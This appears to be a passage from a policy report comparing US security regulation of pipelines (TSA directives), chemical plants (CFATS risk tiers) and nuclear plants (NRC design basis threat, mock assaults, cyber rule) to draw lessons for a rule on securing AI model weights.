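Some duties remained specific for all operators. They must encrypt pipeline-control traffic that crosses the office network, or keep it off that network. They must be able to block traffic to and from internet addresses that they know or suspect to be malicious. They must monitor or block connections from suspected attack servers, and the text gives the exit points of the anonymising network Tor as an example. After an attack, they must, where necessary, save a copy of an infected machine's memory before switching it off. These jobs are much the same in any company, so a common instruction does little harm, and Coglianese and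 Lazer's test would also favour one.

The most interesting of these duties requires each operator to give priority to software updates that fix flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, a public list of weaknesses that attackers have already used. When CISA adds a flaw to the list, the operators' duty changes without any amendment by TSA. The instruction is prescriptive, but its content stays current because an expert body maintains the list. A rule on model weights could refer to a similar list of attacks on AI systems, provided that somebody kept it up to date and the law allowed a regulator to rely on it.

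### The renewals

Three further versions followed, and none of them changed the approach.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 02D | 27 July 2023 | TSA may ask a company to justify leaving a system off its critical list, or require it to add one; companies must resubmit plans they amend after approval; yearly tests cover at least two incident-plan objectives |
| 02E | 27 July 2024 | Operators stay responsible for work they hand to security contractors; companies must assess at least a third of their measures each year; clearer dates for plans and reports |
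| 02F | 3 May 2025 | Same structure; TSA describes its updates to the series as minor |

Dragos (2023) lists the changes in 02D, which closed gaps that a reluctant company could have used. An operator could no longer decide for itself what was in scope, or change an approved plan without sending TSA the new version.

The 2024 changes mostly fix problems in the earlier text. That text required companies to assess 30 percent of their measures each year, which covers only 90 percent in three years. Operators asked for clarification, and TSA changed the figure to one-third. TSA also clarified that an operator remains solely responsible for compliance when it delegates work to a managed security provider, a company that runs security services for others. A rule on securing model weights would need a similar provision, since AI developers rely heavily on cloud companies.

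Under one of the clarified deadlines, a company must submit its next assessment plan within 12 months of the day TSA approved the last one. If TSA takes three months to approve a plan, the cycle can stretch to 15 months.

Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) lists the same sequence of measures for 02F, beginning with critical systems, segmentation and access control. 02F took effect almost three months before its predecessor was due to expire. TSA dates a renewal of the first pipeline directive and one of its rail directives to the same day, so the agency may have wanted to put them on a common schedule.

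If 02F ran for a year, as 02E did, TSA had to renew it by about May 2026. The evidence that it did so is indirect. In January 2026, TSA requested permission in *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) to keep collecting the plans and reports for another three years, the longest period available. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) still described pipeline operators as subject to TSA directives.

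All these versions rest on the emergency power that TSA first used after the Colonial attack. The executive branch's oversight board ratified 02E on 23 August 2024, four weeks after TSA issued it, according to DHS. The power is useful because TSA could switch from one style of rule to another within a year and has to revisit a text that expires every year. But it is an awkward basis for permanent regulation. When 02F took effect, mandatory controls had been in force for almost four years, and TSA had taken public comments on a proposed rule but had not issued a final one to replace the directives. TSA says it wants to make the requirements permanent through a final rule.

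### The proposed regulation of November 2024

When TSA announced 02C in July 2022, it said it would start work on an ordinary regulation. It asked for early feedback later that year, published a full proposal on 7 November 2024, and accepted comments until 5 February 2025.

The proposal would cover about 293 companies and agencies: 115 pipeline operators, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and public transport agencies, and 71 long-distance bus operators. The bus companies would mainly have to report cyber incidents. Higher-risk operators in the other groups would need a full "cyber risk management" programme with three parts.

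1. Once a year, the company compares the security of its whole organisation with a target based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.
2. It writes an operational implementation plan, the successor to the plan under the directive, which names the people responsible and the measures they will take.
3. It writes an assessment plan and reports the results every year.

TSA would still have to approve the programme. The yearly comparison is the largest addition because it would cover the entire company, while the directive covers only critical systems. An operator would also need an incident response plan even if it had no critical systems, and any outside assessors it used would have to be independent.

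The Congressional Research Service puts the estimated cost of compliance at $2.14 billion over ten years. If the bus companies' share is small, that averages nearly $1 million a year for each of the other 222 companies. Costs probably differ a lot between companies, because pipeline companies have already done much of the work under the directives, and TSA has found that the effort varies widely with a company's initial security.

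The Congressional Research Service gives the most attention to the objection that the rules overlap, an issue on which TSA had invited comments. The Coast Guard and CISA, which are also part of the Department of Homeland Security, have written their own cyber rules, and a pipeline terminal at a port could come under all three agencies' rules. After one attack it might have to tell the Coast Guard's reporting centre "without delay", report to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's rule, and report to CISA within 72 hours under CISA's own rule, with three different definitions of an incident. Companies have made the same complaint about federal cyber rules in general. Some participants in a 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that compliance took up to half of their staff's time. Those participants have an interest in lighter rules,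 and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how many sites would fall under overlapping rules.

The complaint is mostly about reporting, and would apply as much to a fixed list of controls as to required outcomes. It contains little evidence that operators want to return to the 2021 approach.

TSA had not issued a final rule by June 2026, nearly four years after announcing the work. A presidential order that tells agencies to remove or reduce regulations may delay the rule further or narrow it. In its plan for fiscal 2026, DHS counted 24 deregulatory actions under that order, no regulatory ones, 19 exempt rules and two unclassified ones. TSA's rule could be among the exempt or unclassified rules, but the totals do not show whether it is. Until TSA finishes the rule, the pipeline requirements continue only as long as the agency keeps renewing its emergency directives.

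### Approvals, inspections and security

The industry's worst fears about approval times did not come true, but TSA has not said how long a typical company waited. Plans were due in late October 2022, and by July 2024 TSA had approved a plan for every operator then on its list, so no approval took more than about 21 months.

For its 2026 statement, TSA asked three pipeline companies about the process. They reported that first submissions had often needed several rounds of revision because operators were confused about what TSA wanted and how much detail to include. TSA says it resolved the problems in one-to-one meetings. Three companies are a very small sample, but the finding is plausible, because a rule that states outcomes leaves open how much evidence will satisfy the reviewer, and the first companies to apply have to find out by trial and error.

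The same statement contains estimates of the time that everyone spends each year now that the plans are in place.

| Task | Hours per operator per year |
|---|---|
| Operator keeps its implementation plan current | 400 |
| Operator keeps its incident response plan current | 80 |
| Operator writes its assessment plan and report | 160 |
| Operator maintains compliance records | 160 |
| TSA reviews the implementation plan | 32 |
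| TSA inspects the operator | 48 |
| TSA reviews the assessment plan | 4 |

An operator therefore spends about 800 hours a year on paperwork, at a cost of roughly $75,000, not counting the security measures themselves. TSA spends 84 hours per operator, or 8,400 hours for a hundred operators, the work of about four full-time staff.

The reviews take little staff time, which makes plan-based regulation look feasible for a small agency, especially one that oversaw only the few companies that train the most capable AI models. But the reviews are also thin. A manager and an analyst spend a total of four working days on the defences of an entire pipeline company, and one inspector spends half a day on its plan for testing them. Experienced reviewers might spot a weak plan in that time, but it would almost certainly be too little to assess a plan that has to stop a foreign intelligence service.

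Industry's tone has changed since 2021. Dragos, whose chief executive had attacked the 2021 directive in the press, called 02C "a good result of that sometimes difficult process" in a paper for its customers. When TSA invited comments on the paperwork in August 2025, it received none. Few people read such notices, so this is weak evidence that industry is content, but it contrasts with the joint letters of 2021 and 2022.

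None of this measures whether pipelines are harder to attack. TSA's figure of a hundred inspections a year is a budgeting estimate, and the agency has not said how many companies failed one. It says it will not publish information it collects under the directives, though it and CISA may use that information to look for trends and warn other companies. The government must by now hold several years of assessment reports, inspection findings and incident reports, but outsiders cannot use them to compare the 2021 list with the plans that replaced it.

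Even with the data, it would be hard to compare the pipeline operators under the directives with the rest. TSA counts more than 2,200 operators in the United States, and the hundred under the directives carry 85 percent of the fuel and gas. Those hundred are bigger and more attractive targets, so simply counting break-ins in each group would be misleading. The share of measures that fail their yearly assessment would be more useful, and TSA could publish it as an industry total without exposing any one company.

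## Chemical plants: performance standards in four risk tiers

TSA's pipeline directive sets a single level of protection for every operator it covers. From 2007 to 2023, TSA's parent department, DHS, regulated the security of high-risk chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which had four levels. The rules were performance-based, and DHS expected more of the plants where an attack could do more harm. A rule on model weights would need both features.

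Congress ordered the programme in a spending law for 2007, and DHS issued the rules in April 2007. The department was concerned that attackers might release a toxic or explosive chemical at the plant, steal chemicals to make weapons, or tamper with chemicals that become dangerous when mixed with something as common as water.

### How DHS placed a plant in a tier

DHS listed more than 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a plant that acquired a threshold quantity had 60 days to fill in an online survey about its chemicals and how it stored them. DHS used the answers and other information to estimate the plant's vulnerability, the threat of a terrorist attack and the likely consequences. It then either released the plant from further duties or assigned it to a tier,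 from Tier 1 (highest risk) to Tier 4.

In 2023 about 45,000 US sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and DHS classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk and assigned them to tiers, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a follow-up audit from September 2026. The high-risk sites included universities, food companies and paint makers as well as large chemical plants.

A DHS fact sheet posted by ICMA (2012), an association of local government managers, says that DHS assigned a preliminary tier after the survey and a final tier after reviewing the plant's own vulnerability assessment. By 2020, DHS instead assigned the tier after the survey, and the plant submitted its vulnerability assessment together with its security plan.

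The government therefore chose the tier, but it relied heavily on what the plant reported. Inspectors later checked the chemicals on site against the survey. A regulator of model weights would find this harder, because it cannot measure a model's dangerous abilities the way it can weigh a tank of chlorine. It would probably depend on the developer's own tests for much of the evidence.

### Eighteen standards and four strengths

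DHS wrote 18 standards. Four aim to keep attackers out by securing the perimeter and the sensitive areas inside it, running entry checks, and delaying an attack long enough for help to arrive. Three cover shipping and storage, theft, and sabotage by insiders, and one covers computers. The rest cover emergency response, the upkeep of security equipment, training, background checks, periods of raised threat, specific threats that DHS identifies, incidents, responsible officials and records.

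A plant had to address all 18 standards, but a standard could require no work if the danger it covered was absent. A plant without computers, for example, had nothing to do under the cyber standard. Where the main danger was theft, DHS suggested tracking stock, searching people on their way out and never leaving one person alone with the chemicals. Vehicle barriers mattered less at these plants. Most of these anti-theft measures have a counterpart for model weights.

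Each standard had the same text for every tier. DHS's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009), which is nearly 200 pages long, describes the performance DHS would expect at each tier. For example, the standard on perimeters only requires a plant to secure and monitor its perimeter, and the guidance describes the performance expected at each of the four tiers.

| Perimeter | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
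|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Thwart most | Thwart or delay most | Delay a significant portion | Delay a portion |
| Chance that a break-in goes undetected | Extremely low | Very low | Low | Not stated; the plant needs a system to monitor and report break-ins |
| Chance that a vehicle forces its way in | Very low, anywhere on the perimeter | Low, anywhere on the perimeter | Reduced, anywhere on the perimeter | Reduced, at the entrances |

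These descriptions are performance-based, and they show that one short duty can be set at several levels of protection. But the levels are distinguished mostly by adjectives, so a plant and an inspector could easily disagree about whether a fence gave intruders a "very low" or a "low" chance of getting through. The grading is also inconsistent in places. A "reliable" monitoring system in Tier 3 has to work in ambient light, while the example system for Tier 4, the lower-risk tier, works in all lighting conditions.

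The descriptions also don't specify who the intruder is. A fence that stops most trespassers may not slow down an armed team. The guidance lists attack scenarios, including a truck bomb and an assault team, but DHS wrote that plants did not have to be able to defend against each of them. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, describe the attacker a plant must withstand, and RAND's security levels for weights work similarly.

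### The cyber standard

The cybersecurity standard requires a plant to "deter cyber sabotage", partly by preventing unauthorised access to process controls, critical business systems and other sensitive systems. The guidance barely distinguishes between the tiers here, and its summary gives all four the same goal, a "low risk of a successful attack" on critical systems.

Twenty-five more specific targets follow the summary. Seventeen are the same for every tier, including those on passwords, outside connections and software updates. The other eight have a stricter version for higher tiers and a lighter one for lower tiers. This table shows most of the differences.

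| Subject | Higher tiers | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Near real time, with immediate alerts; daily review of logs | Monitoring with no stated speed; weekly review of logs |
| Response to incidents | A team available at every hour of the year | A team, with no stated hours |
| Division of IT work | Three different people manage, administer and secure the systems | One person may not do all three jobs |
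| Training | Before a person gets access to critical systems | Within a reasonable period of getting access |
| Network records | List of critical systems, plus diagrams of how they connect | List of critical systems |
| Audits | "Regular" | "Periodic" |

Several of these entries name a control or a routine, so the cyber guidance is more prescriptive than the perimeter guidance. This is probably because degrees of computer security are harder to describe than how difficult a fence is to climb. The differences that can be checked, such as daily or weekly log reviews, are the prescriptive ones. A weight-security rule that graded its levels this way would need a bigger gap between them, since a thief could finish copying the weights long before a weekly review.

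DHS staff also used a separate internal scale, which rated each plant by how far its chemicals and security depended on networked systems. In February 2020, officials estimated that 76 percent of plants had minimal dependence, 20 percent partial and 4 percent significant. The inspectors' handbook linked each rating to measures that a plant should have before approval. At the lowest rating, these were basics such as access control, password management and training. According to GAO, the handbook added network monitoring only for plants with significant dependence, although the 2009 guidance suggested it for every tier.

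It makes sense to separate how much harm an attack could do from how easily someone could attack by computer. A very dangerous plant with hand-operated valves needs strong fences more than log reviews. The same distinction would help with model weights, because a dangerous model the developer keeps offline is easier to protect than one customers use all day.

### What inspectors could not demand

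Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plant's security plan for including or omitting a particular measure. The ban suits a performance-based rule because it stops officials from turning example measures into a compulsory checklist. It also weakened their position in negotiations with plants.

If a plant let its engineers log in to the control system from home with only a password, a reviewer could not reject its plan just because it didn't require a second proof of identity. The reviewer would have had to show that the plant's measures, taken together, left more than a low risk of a successful attack. If DHS rejected the plan, the plant could take the dispute to a neutral adjudicator. GAO found that, in practice, analysts made suggestions for plants to consider.

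A reviewer could have made a stronger case with test results, but inspectors did not run penetration tests on plants' networks or touch the systems, because doing so might have disrupted a running plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked. If a demonstration would break the plant's own policies, the plant could refuse, and the inspector then asked for more documents.

So inspectors could not require a particular control, and they had no independent way to measure the result. They had the most power after approval, when a plant that failed to carry out its own plan could face civil penalties. In practice, the outcome-based standard became a duty to follow an agreed plan, as happened with TSA's approved plans.

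The weak bargaining position had one benefit. Company representatives told GAO in the 2026 audit that their close relationships with agency staff let them discuss vulnerabilities without fear of sanctions. GAO spoke to only six companies and three associations, all with an interest in friendly regulation. But a regulator that learns about weaknesses early can help fix them, and AI developers are unlikely to volunteer weaknesses to an agency that will punish them for it.

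The strictest model that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI developers also uses tiers and approved plans, but it adds independent penetration testing by the government and goals for protection against nation-state attackers. These additions would give inspectors the evidence that the chemical inspectors lacked.

### From survey to inspection, and the queue

After DHS assigned a tier, a plant went through these steps:

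1. Within 120 days it submitted a vulnerability assessment and a site security plan, which listed its existing and planned measures under each standard.
2. Analysts at headquarters reviewed the plan and, if it passed this check, sent a letter of authorisation.
3. Inspectors visited to see whether the plan matched the plant, and worked with the company to revise it.
4. DHS approved the plan, and the plant had to carry it out.
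5. Inspectors returned 12 to 18 months later to check compliance, and were meant to come back about every two years.

Unlike a TSA review, this process included a visit before approval, which made it more thorough and much slower. In 2013 GAO estimated that DHS, at 30 to 40 approvals a month, would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue. DHS sped up, and by 2015 GAO expected it to finish the remaining 900 or so plans within about a year. Still, many dangerous plants had operated for years under the programme without an approved plan. TSA later avoided part of this problem by keeping its old list of requirements in force while it reviewed plans.

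In 2014 Congress tried to shorten the queue for plan approval by creating an expedited route for plants in Tiers 3 and 4. The law required DHS to write prescriptive guidance naming measures sufficient to meet the performance standards, and a plant that chose to adopt them could get its plan approved faster. Few plants used this option, according to a 2017 GAO report listed in testimony by GAO's Nathan Anderson (2019). The timing may explain this, as most plants had already written an ordinary plan. A similar option may suit the lower security levels for model weights better if it is available from the start, because a small developer could follow the prescribed measures while a larger one proposed its own design.

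The programme was still short of staff after the queue shrank. In July 2019 it had 136 inspectors for about 3,300 plants, roughly 24 plants each. It also had two expert cyber analysts at headquarters, whose work included reviewing the cyber part of security plans. A weight-security regulator would need more of this scarce cyber expertise per site.

### Guidance that nobody updated

In 2020 GAO reported that DHS had not reviewed or updated its cyber guidance in more than ten years. The programme had no process for doing so, even though DHS had written in 2009 that it would probably update the document periodically. Chemical Facility Security News (2020), a specialist blog, described the cyber section as seven pages of general advice.

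The guidance is old enough to warn about floppy disks and personal digital assistants, the handheld organisers that people carried before smartphones. Programme officials told GAO that a review could be useful because of newer technology such as cloud computing. In 2014, DHS had compared the cyber targets with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and found no significant gaps, but it noted that better protection of removable media and control over system changes might strengthen the standard. Neither suggestion led to a new edition.

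It is hard to say how much harm this did. The guidance was not binding, so a company could use newer methods without asking for an exemption. Two of the five industry associations GAO interviewed said their larger members had already moved beyond the document, and three said it was still a helpful baseline. But Nathan Anderson, who directed the audit, told Chemistry World that there was "very little assurance" that plants were secure.

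Small companies relied most on the old guidance because they had the least expertise. A large company can work out for itself what a low risk of attack requires, but a small one copies the examples. Inspectors also used the guidance to judge plans, so it influenced what they accepted. The standard's performance-based wording had kept it current, but the detailed guidance on what it meant became outdated.

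A legislator who writes a broad duty for AI developers and leaves the detail to guidance would face the same risk sooner, because AI-specific defences are likely to change faster. Unlike TSA's directive, DHS's guidance had no expiry date to force a review. After the audit, CISA, which ran the programme, adopted a directive that GAO accepted as a remedy. It provided for immediate warnings to plants about new cyber threats, quarterly updates and longer-term reviews of the main guidance. A rule on weights could include such a schedule from the start.

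### The programme since 2023

CFATS would expire unless Congress renewed it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer recess, Axios (2023) reported. The authority expired on 28 July.

CISA's web page on the cyber standard, *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 8*, carries a notice that the agency cannot inspect plants or require them to follow their security plans. All the approved plans therefore lost their legal force at once. The roughly 100 inspectors turned to a separate voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray, then CISA's associate director for chemical security, wrote that the country had no such regulatory programme for the first time in 15 years.

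Representative Andrew Garbarino (2024) proposed an amendment that would have reserved $70 million to run the programme, but in September 2026 GAO still described it as discontinued. High-risk plants now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and the agency has cut most of its voluntary on-site assessments.

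CISA officials and companies said the most serious loss was the end of background checks against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. Companies cannot do this check themselves because the government controls the list. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS declined, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting, which would raise the same concerns.

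There is no good public evidence of whether Tier 1 plants were harder to attack than Tier 4 plants. The programme never properly measured how far it reduced plants' vulnerability, though GAO urged it to do so in 2018. Comparing plants before and after the lapse might have shown what the rules achieved, but CISA has not formally assessed the effect of ending the programme. When GAO asked for the old inspection data for its 2026 audit, CISA no longer kept them in a form that the auditors could readily review.

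## Nuclear plants: rules built around a defined attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, publishes a description of the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The chemical programme had no equivalent. Nuclear plants must also prove their defences in mock assaults.

### The attacker on paper

The NRC has two design basis threats. One is sabotage that would release radiation, which every power reactor must be able to prevent. The other is theft of material suitable for nuclear weapons. Two fuel factories in Virginia and Tennessee, which handle highly enriched uranium, must defend against both. The theft threat is closer to the problem of protecting model weights, although stolen uranium would be missing from the factory's stock, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

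The eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations, contains the public text. It describes nearly the same attackers for both threats:

- People: well trained, with military skills, "willing to kill or be killed", and able to find the equipment they need to reach. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or several.
- Inside help: someone who passes on information, or who also opens doors, disables alarms and joins the fighting.
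- Equipment: automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water.
- Bombs: a truck bomb or a boat bomb, which the attackers may combine with an assault.
- "A cyber attack", with no further description.

The text doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC shares such details with the plants but not with the public.

In a well-known old version from the 1990s, the threat was a team of three, helped by one insider who supplied information but did not fight, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine reports that this threat had not changed significantly since the 1970s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which involved nineteen hijackers, the NRC revised the threat by order in April 2003. It later wrote similar requirements into its general regulations through its *Design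 Basis Threat* rule.

The NRC could have required more of every plant at any time by rewriting this description. But for about twenty years it hardly changed it, and a plant could meet the standard while preparing for a much smaller attack than terrorists could mount. The revised description still leaves out attacks from the air (World Nuclear News, *NRC updates terrorism regulations*), though a separate 2009 rule requires plants to have procedures for aircraft threats (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, 2014).

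RAND's security levels for weights also name an attacker, but they do it differently.

| | Design basis threat | RAND's attack grades |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the attacker | Tactics, weapons, vehicles, inside help | People, skills, time, budget |
| Numbers | Secret | Public |
| Grades | One for sabotage, one for theft | Five |
| Strongest attacker | Mainly non-state groups | The most capable states |
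| Evidence that the defence works | Mock assaults and inspections | Expert judgement that a list of controls is roughly sufficient |

The number of attackers is kept secret because anyone who knew it could bring more people than the plant is required to stop. RAND's attacker budgets are so rough that publishing them reveals little that would help an attacker, and a company can discuss them freely with its suppliers.

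The limit to non-state groups matters more. The NRC doesn't expect a private guard force to fight off a foreign army, but the two highest security levels for weights concern attacks by states. A regulator that wrote rules like the NRC's for those levels would have to decide how much of the defence a company must provide and how much the government should.

### How a mock assault works

Congress made the exercises compulsory in 2005. Under the law, quoted in the NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC must hold "force-on-force" exercises at least once every three years, simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

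According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, an inspection went like this:

1. Inspectors walked around the site, learned how many guards defended it and from where, and played out attacks on a model of the plant.
2. They wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command.
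3. A mock attack force carried out the scenarios, with electronic equipment in place of bullets and explosives. The plant's normal guards stayed on duty while a second team of guards fought the attackers.
4. The attackers won if they could "destroy" a full target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.
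5. The plant put temporary measures in place for any serious weakness and then worked on a lasting fix.

The NRC sorted each exercise into one of four results.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant did not show that it could carry out its defence effectively | 2 |
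| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody could judge it | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place in 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants. The NRC cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of the government shutdown. Between 2018 and 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year.

The NRC gave all eight failures its mildest rating, "very low" security significance, which seems strange given that the defenders lost. The staff paper argues that simulations and time-outs can skew an exercise, and the plant has to correct the weakness in any case. The results are still much better evidence than the chemical inspectors had, though a few staged attacks on one site cannot prove that it would withstand the next one.

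### Criticisms of the exercises

One complaint is that the plant knows the mock attack is coming, because it hosts the inspectors beforehand and has to schedule a second guard team. The warning is reasonable, since somebody must protect the real reactor during the exercise and armed guards might mistake an unannounced assault for a real one. But it means that the exercise tests the defence plan and a prepared team more than the alertness of an ordinary night shift. Tests of weight security could avoid much of this problem, because authorised hackers can attack a company's network without warning its security staff.

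Critics also ask who plays the attacker. The NRC currently provides the mock attack force and the laser equipment, but in early April 2026 the commissioners decided to hand the exercises over to the plants. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) sets out two stages. During the current cycle, which runs to 2028, plants may take a larger part in writing the scenarios. After that, each plant will conduct one exercise, and the NRC will only observe.

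Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security, called the future exercises a "stage-managed event." In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argues that the conflict of interest violates the 2005 law. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), however, says the agency keeps the power to review and approve scenarios. Under the staff's plan, the NRC chooses the targets, the directions of attack and the attacker's characteristics, and the plant writes the detailed script from these.

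That answer is reasonable for the current cycle but weaker for the years after 2028, when plants will run the exercises. The NRC has until June 2028 to plan the handover. The staff paper had listed doubts about independence as a drawback of even giving plants a larger part in the scripts.

Another dispute concerns how difficult the mock attacks should be. The companies that have to pass the tests are developing a scoring method, modelled on one the Department of Energy uses, that would limit the difficulty by capping the number of threat features in a single scenario. The NRC's staff will evaluate the method before using it. They also plan to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings, and to check for those weaknesses in other inspections. The staff want to avoid scenarios that no private guard force could be expected to handle.

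The commissioners also approved the staff's proposal for a new way of describing exercise results. The NRC will drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise will no longer be a violation in itself. The staff hope to end a "win or lose" mindset that led to disputes over scenarios, and plants may admit weaknesses more readily. But the annual report to Congress will no longer include a count of failures, the only simple public measure of how well the defences work.

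### A cyber rule without a list of controls

In March 2009 the NRC extended the same approach to computers with section 73.54 of its regulations. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that its systems are "adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat". It covers computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and supporting systems whose failure would harm those functions. The plant must prevent attackers from corrupting data or software, blocking access to the systems, or disrupting their operation.

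Section 73.54 leaves the choice of controls to the plant and doesn't mention passwords, software updates or firewalls. The plant must analyse its systems, identify the ones that need protection, and write a cyber security plan for the NRC's approval. Plants had to submit these plans by 23 November 2009. The detailed procedures stay at the plant, where inspectors can read them. In the terms used for the pipeline rules, the section combines a performance-based duty with a plan-based one.

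Two guidance documents then supplied the controls. The NRC published *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), known as Regulatory Guide 5.71, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), known as NEI 08-09. Each lists more than a hundred controls, drawn largely from NIST's general catalogues, on matters such as access, logging, removable media and training. Regulatory Guide 5.71 came out in January 2010, about two months after the plans were due.

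Neither document is law. A later draft of the guide, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes its contents as one approach that the agency's staff consider acceptable. But the catalogue is voluntary only until a plant writes it into its plan and the NRC approves the plan. The plant then has to follow it, although the regulation hasn't changed, and inspectors can check the plant's compliance control by control.

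### Why both sides wanted the list

The catalogue made approval predictable for operators. A company that used the standard template could expect the same decision as others that used it, and could share software, training and consultants with them. With its own approach, it would have had to persuade reviewers that the plan gave "high assurance" against an attack that the public text describes in three words. The industry wrote one of the two catalogues itself, which suggests that it did not see the list as imposed by the regulator. Operators still value predictability. When the NRC consulted them about simpler inspections in 2025, some worried that too much flexibility would make it hard to prepare.

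Inspectors can stage a mock gun battle with lasers, but a realistic cyber attack on a running reactor's controls could cause an accident. Their cyber inspections therefore check a sample of a plant's security measures. A written catalogue of measures gives inspectors a definite list to compare with the plant and makes it easier to treat two plants alike. It also helps an agency with limited cyber expertise. The NRC still relies on outside specialists for these inspections, and the commissioners have asked the staff to assess whether the agency could do the work itself by 2029.

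The NRC finished its first round of cyber inspections in 2016, seven years after adopting the rule. Regular cyber inspections began in 2022, and cybersecurity has consistently produced more findings than any other security subject since then. In 2025, inspectors completed 285 inspection procedures at power plants. The 26 that concerned cybersecurity produced 41 of the year's 61 findings.

This could mean that computers are the plants' weakest point, or that a long list gives inspectors more ways to find a fault. Of the 61 findings, 59 were of very low significance. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature. It has already decided to inspect every three years instead of every two, which the staff estimate will cut the average effort at each site from 35 hours a year to 21. The staff acknowledged that inspectors may find a problem later if the plant doesn't find it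 first.

### Hundreds or thousands of devices

A control list takes more work to satisfy when it applies to more devices. If a plant has 1,000 protected devices and a catalogue of 100 controls, it may have to account for 100,000 combinations, either by applying the control or by explaining why an alternative is adequate. The industry therefore tried to reduce the number of protected devices.

In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to narrow section 73.54 to cover only systems needed to prevent damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, and systems whose failure would cause an emergency shutdown. It said plants were applying controls to "hundreds to thousands" of devices, most of them with no direct connection to a release of radiation. Its examples included fax machines, pagers, calculators and hand-held calibration tools.

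The NRC took seven years to refuse. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) answers the petition's three main arguments:

- The institute said that the NRC had added the broad wording in 2009 without consulting the public. The NRC replied that its 2006 draft already covered computers that could affect safety, security or emergency preparedness.
- The institute said that the rule went beyond its original purpose of preventing sabotage. The NRC replied that an attacker can cause sabotage indirectly, by way of a less important device, and that emergency systems limit the harm if an attack succeeds.
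- The institute said that the cost was unjustified. The NRC replied that the rule never required plants to protect every device. Each plant has to analyse which ones could harm an important function if an attacker took them over.

The second reply is convincing, because intruders commonly enter through a minor system and work towards a valuable one. The third is correct about the wording but does less to answer the practical complaint. A cautious company will list too many devices, because it has to defend any omission to an inspector, while including a device only adds paperwork. The NRC accepted part of this point. Its 2019 review found that the guidance on choosing devices needed revision, and it chose to fix the guidance and keep the rule.

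A rule on model weights would face the same argument. The weights may be stored in a few places, but many other machines can reach them or hold credentials for them. A rule limited to the servers that store the weights would miss these indirect routes, while one covering every connected laptop would repeat the calculator problem.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, including security rules that would "reduce unnecessary burdens". When the NRC announced its proposal in June 2026, Chairman Ho Nieh said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC 2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many prescriptive requirements for physical security with performance-based ones and move much of the old detail into voluntary guidance.

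| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the plant's own strategy needs |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full exercise | Every year | Once every three years |
| Lighting | A fixed level | Any technology that detects intruders well enough |
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |

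The last change may matter less than it seems, since the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements. A plant could also rely entirely on police or other outside forces for its armed response if the commissioners approved.

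In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objected that the proposed changes were meant to save owners money, and that local police have other priorities and too little training for such an attack. He welcomed stricter protection for some nuclear fuels that thieves might want for weapons.

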